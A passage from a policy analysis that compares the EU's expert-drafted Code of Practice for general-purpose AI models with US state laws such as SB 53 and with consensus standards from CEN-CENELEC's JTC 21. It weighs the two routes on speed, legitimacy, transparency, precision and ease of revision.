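In September 2026 Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and independent audits. Meta, xAI and four other companies joined the accord, which no regulator can enforce.

Both subjects also appear in the Code, but that is only a resemblance. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier, so the idea of audits also had a closer source. Meta and xAI both signed the accord despite their objections to the Code, so it probably does not commit companies to the Code's terms. As a set of promises to a US president, it is more like the White House commitments of 2023.

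The Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart predate the Code, so they can't be evidence of its influence. If the Code shares ideas with them, its drafters may have borrowed those ideas. The OECD's reporting framework has a newer, 2026 version, but it monitors the Hiroshima code.

### Whether the companies' own frameworks explain the similarities

California's legislators drew partly on existing company practice when they wrote SB 53. They wrote in the bill's findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some developers did not report enough about them. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would "formalize practices" that the company and many other developers already followed. The comparison by Stelling and colleagues showed that the Code's drafters also built on company practice.

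The dates also fit this explanation. Anthropic's scaling policy and the Seoul commitments both came before the Code's first draft, so California would have had a model for its framework requirement even without the EU's Code.

Company frameworks account for less of the laws' other duties. CSIS notes that incident reporting is common in the laws but not necessarily in the Seoul commitments or the model rules that Anthropic proposed to legislators. The 72-hour reporting deadline was already in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed before the Code's first draft appeared. CSIS compares this deadline with those for reporting data breaches. Fines for companies that break their own promises are also unlikely to have originated with the companies.

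CSIS calls the wider process "coevolution". The same few developers and many of the same civil society groups commented on the drafts in Europe and the United States. Some of the same experts were also involved in both places. Yoshua Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047 before he led one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency section and co-wrote the California report that SB 53 was meant to implement.

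This is a better explanation than the "Brussels effect", in which other governments or companies adopt EU rules because the European market is so large. But the Code may still have had some influence. Bommasani had been working on it for months when the California report came out in June 2025, and he could have carried ideas from either one to the other.

American legislators also had a reason not to cite the Code even if they used it. The Trump administration had opposed it, and CSIS urges the US government not to treat the state laws as imported European rules. The lack of citations is therefore weaker evidence against the Code's influence than it would be in a friendlier political climate.

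The same climate may shape a federal law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS finds that the draft's rules for frontier models have the same main elements as the state laws. If Congress passed the draft, SB 53 would have a much stronger claim than the Code to be the model for American regulation.

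Companies may give the Code some effect in the United States through the frameworks they publish. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that addresses both SB 53 and the Code, according to CIO Dive. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under it, so a safety measure that OpenAI included to satisfy the Code could become enforceable in California.

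## Expert-drafted codes compared with consensus standards

The first harmonised standard under the AI Act took effect in October 2026, 15 months after the Code came out. It covers quality management for high-risk AI systems, so it does not help providers of general-purpose models. At the end of May 2026 the European Commission still described the standards in development as specific to high-risk systems, and it does not appear to have requested any for general-purpose models since.

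### What JTC 21 has delivered

JTC 21 is covering the ten areas of the Commission's request with five main standards and several narrower ones, for example on bias and computer vision. According to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the Commission's first request set a deadline of April 2025, and the updated request moved it to August 2026. The presentation also mentions three difficulties: the subject is technically complex, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined had never written a standard.

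In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive these drafts for information and final comments. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. A country that supported a draft overall but objected to one clause would therefore lose its second chance to insist on a change.

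The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to be ready. The catalogue entry for CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026, so the national bodies apparently did vote on this one. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers that follow the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act.

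EN 18286 covers Article 17, which is only one of the eight articles in the Commission's request, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything". No other standard for the AI Act appears to have reached the Official Journal by early December.

### Eleven months against three years

The Code took just over 11 months, from the call for participants on 30 July 2024 to the final text on 10 July 2025. JTC 21 took about 38 months from the Commission's request in May 2023 to the adoption of its first standard, and most of the programme is still unfinished.

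The comparison is unfair to JTC 21 in some ways. The committee started work before legislators had agreed on the Act, whereas the Code's drafters had a final law to work from. A standard that creates a presumption of conformity also needs requirements that an authority can check, while the Code's drafters could let companies set their own risk limits. But the committee took 38 months to produce a standard on management procedures, which is probably an easier subject than measuring the accuracy or robustness of an AI system.

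JTC 21's secretariat defends the slower method by arguing that consensus is crucial to high-quality standards. This is the best argument for taking longer, since a text that companies, consumer groups and national bodies have all accepted should cause fewer disputes later. But the emergency measures weaken this argument. To save time, CEN and CENELEC let a few people write the drafts and everyone else comment, which is close to how the Code was written.

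### Whose expertise counts

The European Commission argued in February 2026 that industry must take part in writing standards, because the work requires highly technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems.

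The Code is a partial counterexample, because the AI Office excluded people with conflicts of interest from the drafting and the chairs still learned what companies knew through workshops and written comments. However, independent drafters depend on what companies choose to tell them, and a company has little reason to volunteer that one of its methods works badly.

The Code's method also let the AI Office choose drafters for their knowledge of the most advanced models. JTC 21 takes experts through the national standards bodies, so nobody selects the committee as a whole. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all its draft standards and found problems with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. These problems may have come more from poor coordination than from lack of knowledge, but a group of 13 drafters has fewer coordination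 problems.

### Corporate weight in JTC 21

Around 200 people registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The confederation is one of four organisations that receive EU funding to represent particular interests in standardisation. The others represent small businesses, consumers and the environment.

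Their influence in JTC 21 varies. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumer organisation, ANEC, has experts in every working group. The environmental organisation, ECOS, mostly follows the work. The Commission gives the four organisations an average of about €4.2 million a year in total for all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. The Commission acknowledges that they still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

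Individual experts can also get help from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 standards experts, or roughly €7,800 each. That might cover some travel and a few weeks of work, whereas a large company can pay an employee to attend meetings for years.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which also criticised the drafting of the Code, describes AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". In reply, the Commission cited a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

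Both claims are hard to check because the survey results are on an internal platform, the Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. "Independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients. Even reliable membership numbers would not measure influence, and an expert who writes the first version of a clause has more influence than ten who attend one meeting.

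### What the EU's Court of Justice decided

Two rulings have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. One was *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which the EU Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law in an Irish builder's dispute with a supplier over defective stone. The court relied partly on the Commission's role, which includes "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

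The Commission then tightened its procedures, writing new guidance for its officials and beginning to cite standards in the section of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. However, closer legal checks take time. Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, argues that the legislator must balance its interest in legal certainty against the need for good standards within a reasonable period.

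The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned the Commission's refusal, because of copyright, to give two non-profit organisations copies of four harmonised standards. The court found that the public interest in disclosure prevailed. The Council of the EU reports that people can now read eligible standards through online portals run by the Commission and the national standards bodies. EN 18286 was cited in October, so the ruling should apply to it too. The Code has been free to read since its first draft.

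A cited standard gives companies more certainty than the Code, but these rulings show that its stronger legal effect also turns a text written largely by private bodies into law. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, calls for a specific check on new legislation to ensure that it does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. Legally, the Code avoids this problem because it gives no presumption of conformity.

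### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents, and to require consultants to name their clients. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 26 September (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025).

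The Commission replied that draft standards and minutes are not part of EU law, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not give the public a right to see them. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It had already told the Observatory that it did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents on the experts' affiliations. But seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and five from the AI Office had access to the committee's folders. Officials could therefore follow the work closely, but the public could not obtain the papers from them.

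Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho was not satisfied and pointed out in a letter of April 2026 that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also require disclosure of drafting documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission to improve transparency in the standards bodies' work on AI, though she cannot force it to act (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

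### A code without a vote

The best argument for the legitimacy of standards is that they are put to a vote. The AI Office appointed the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs, who could overrule everyone else. As Torchio and Goodger point out, EU law regulates how standards are developed but has no such rules for codes of practice, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion.

Standards also remain open to challenge after adoption. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation. The Act has no equivalent procedure for a code, although the AI Board can give its opinion.

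Still, a vote in CEN or CENELEC is not a democratic decision. The voters are national standards bodies, and the Commission describes standardisation as a private, market-driven activity. The Code's process was more open in some respects. The public knew who wrote it and could read three drafts, whereas JTC 21's members are not allowed to reveal each other's affiliations and its drafts normally become public only at the enquiry stage.

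A more serious objection applies to both methods. ANEC insists that standards are technical tools and "must not decide fundamental rights", which should be left to legislators. Yet 13 experts made such a decision when they settled whether every signatory should have to assess discrimination. A standards committee would have faced the same choice, because the Act does not settle it, and putting it to a vote would not have made it a technical decision.

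### Whether a standard would be more precise

Supporters of standards can point to how exact standards are in other fields. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes EU specifications for medical tests for HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19. These leave manufacturers little room for misunderstanding because they set the number of experiments, who should carry them out, what they should measure and the results a test must achieve.

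The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards includes clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. Much of the Code's Safety and Security chapter would fail these checks, since each signatory decides where its risk tiers begin.

But AI standards have not reached that level either. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the Joint Research Centre assessed eight promising standards and found all of them middling or poor in maturity and detail. They attribute this partly to the technology. Engineers can check conventional software component by component and then check how the components work together, but they cannot do this with a machine-learning model. They have to rely on tests, which may not predict how the model behaves in a new situation.

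The experts on standards committees are also reluctant to set limits on risks to fundamental rights, because they feel they lack the expertise and the authority. A committee asked to standardise the Safety and Security chapter now would probably produce something much like it, with more detailed test procedures but no agreed limit for acceptable risk. The greater precision of standards is therefore a reason to write them once the science has matured, but only a weak reason to prefer them now.

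### Which is easier to revise

The AI Office can start revising the Code whenever it sees the need. JTC 21 can also start revising a standard as soon as it has published it, but the new version must go through another enquiry and a new assessment before the Commission can cite it. A code is therefore better suited than a standard to models that change within months.

So far the advantage is theoretical, because the AI Office has not revised the Code, even after the incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in its reporting deadlines. Slow revision also benefits companies that have built their procedures around a standard, since they can expect the text to stay the same for some years. This stability matters more for quality management than for tests of dangerous capabilities, where last year's method may already be inadequate.

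### International reach

Standards should have a clear advantage over the Code in international reach. Agreements between the European and international standards bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO standard in full, and a company that follows it can use the same compliance work in many countries. The Code has had little demonstrable influence on legislation outside the EU, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

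The AI Act limits this advantage. The Commission found the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, so a company that sells high-risk systems in Europe and elsewhere may now need to follow both that standard and EN 18286.

International standards also bring foreign influence. In November 2026 the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that the EU had adopted an international standard on data quality for AI, developed under Chinese leadership. The information came from a press conference by China's market regulator, and adopting a standard is different from citing it under the AI Act. Still, the report shows why BEUC wants the Commission to be able to require that only European bodies draft the standards it requests. That would give Europe more control but reduce the international reach that makes standards attractive.

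### Using the Code as a first draft

Torchio and Goodger call the Code a "dynamic testing ground" for the Act's standards. The obvious way to combine expert drafting with consensus standard-setting would be to give the Code to a standards committee as its first draft. The committee would start with a complete text and some evidence of how companies had applied it.

A standards body could not simply approve the Code's text. ECOS (2025) agrees that preparation can speed up standardisation, but argues that an early draft is "merely a starting point" and should become the working draft only if all stakeholders agree. Groups that felt shut out of the Code's drafting would be unlikely to agree without reopening the old disputes.

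Some parts of the Code would also be much easier to convert than others:

| Part of the Code | Prospects as a standard |
|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | Good, because an authority can check whether each field is complete |
| Deadlines for incident reports | Good, although the Act defines serious incidents more narrowly than the Code |
| Security measures | Fairly good, because many of them, such as encryption, are established practice |
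| Copyright opt-outs | Poor until rightsholders and developers agree on more protocols |
| Risk tiers and safety margins | Poor, because each company sets its own |
| Staffing and risk culture | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because, under the Commission's checklist, standards should preferably set requirements for a product rather than for a company's competence or resources. A strict reading would exclude most of Commitment 8. But EN 18286 also covers how a company organises itself, because Article 17 requires a quality management system. Articles 53 and 55 contain no such explicit requirement, so a standard on responsibility within the company would have a weaker legal basis.

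### How a UK code became a European standard

The UK has already tried this approach on a narrower subject. In January 2025 the government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to end of life. It intended from the outset to submit the code to ETSI, the third European standards body, which specialises in telecommunications and digital technology. ETSI published a technical specification based on the code that April and had turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, by early 2026.

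The whole process took about a year, less than a third of the time JTC 21 needed for its first standard. The government had planned for a standard while still working on its code, and the code's principles were already in the form of requirements. ETSI also differs from CEN and CENELEC in that companies and governments can join it directly.

The subject also made ETSI's task easier. Companies and governments both want to prevent attackers from tampering with AI systems, and security experts had a long tradition of standards to build on. ETSI did not have to decide how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or what developers owe copyright holders.

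The case is therefore a good precedent for the Code's security measures but a poor one for its risk tiers. It also shows that producing a standard quickly is not enough to give those who follow it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. ETSI's standard gives no such presumption because the Commission sent its requests for the Act only to CEN and CENELEC. A standard based on the Code would not give one either unless the Commission requested it.

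### Specifications written by the Commission

Pouget and Zuhdi recommend that the Commission consider writing common specifications for fundamental rights, an area where standards committees hesitate. For example, the Commission might decide that a recruitment system needs investigation if its scores for men and women consistently differ by 20%. Because the Commission is accountable to the European Parliament, it has a better claim to make that choice than a technical committee does.

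The drawback is that the Commission also enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so it would write the specifications, judge whether a provider had followed them and impose the fine. The Code is at least drafted by independent experts.

In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, even for high-risk systems, where standards were late. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered inadequate standards.

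The Commission cannot yet write common specifications for general-purpose models, but a proposed reform could change the conditions for such specifications. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the regulation would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official system, and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. It would also cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four.

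These changes might give parts of the Code stronger legal effect without a full standard. The conditions in the final law, which Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate, would determine whether a code of practice could count as an outside specification.

### Regular revision

The least ambitious option is to keep the Code and update it. Torchio and Goodger expect a review by 2027 at the latest. They want the updated Code to require interim Model Reports before a model's release and to restore the whistleblower protection that the drafters removed from earlier versions. They also call for official rules on how to draft codes, with better transparency and fairer representation.

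Such rules would answer part of the objection about legitimacy. The Commission could, for instance, publish the list of participants, give every group the same access to the drafters, and require the drafters to explain why they rejected a major comment. Each step would add some time, but far less than seeking consensus among national standards bodies.

### What would make the Code permanent

A standard for general-purpose models can become harmonised only if the Commission has requested it, so the Code would become permanent in practice if the Commission never requested one.

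The interim period will in any case last for years. If the Commission sent a request in January 2027, JTC 21 would finish a first standard in March 2030 if it worked as fast as it did on EN 18286. The standard would arrive in January 2031 at the average speed the Commission hopes to achieve with its reform, and in January 2033 at the current average speed.

Legislators could also make the Code permanent in law by removing the words that limit its use, or by giving a presumption of conformity to codes that the Commission has found adequate. They showed no interest in doing so in July 2026, when they instead abolished the power to formally approve a code.

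The Code's success could have the same effect. If it works well, the Commission has little reason to start a slow and contentious process to replace it, and signatories that have built their procedures around the Code have little reason to ask for a replacement.
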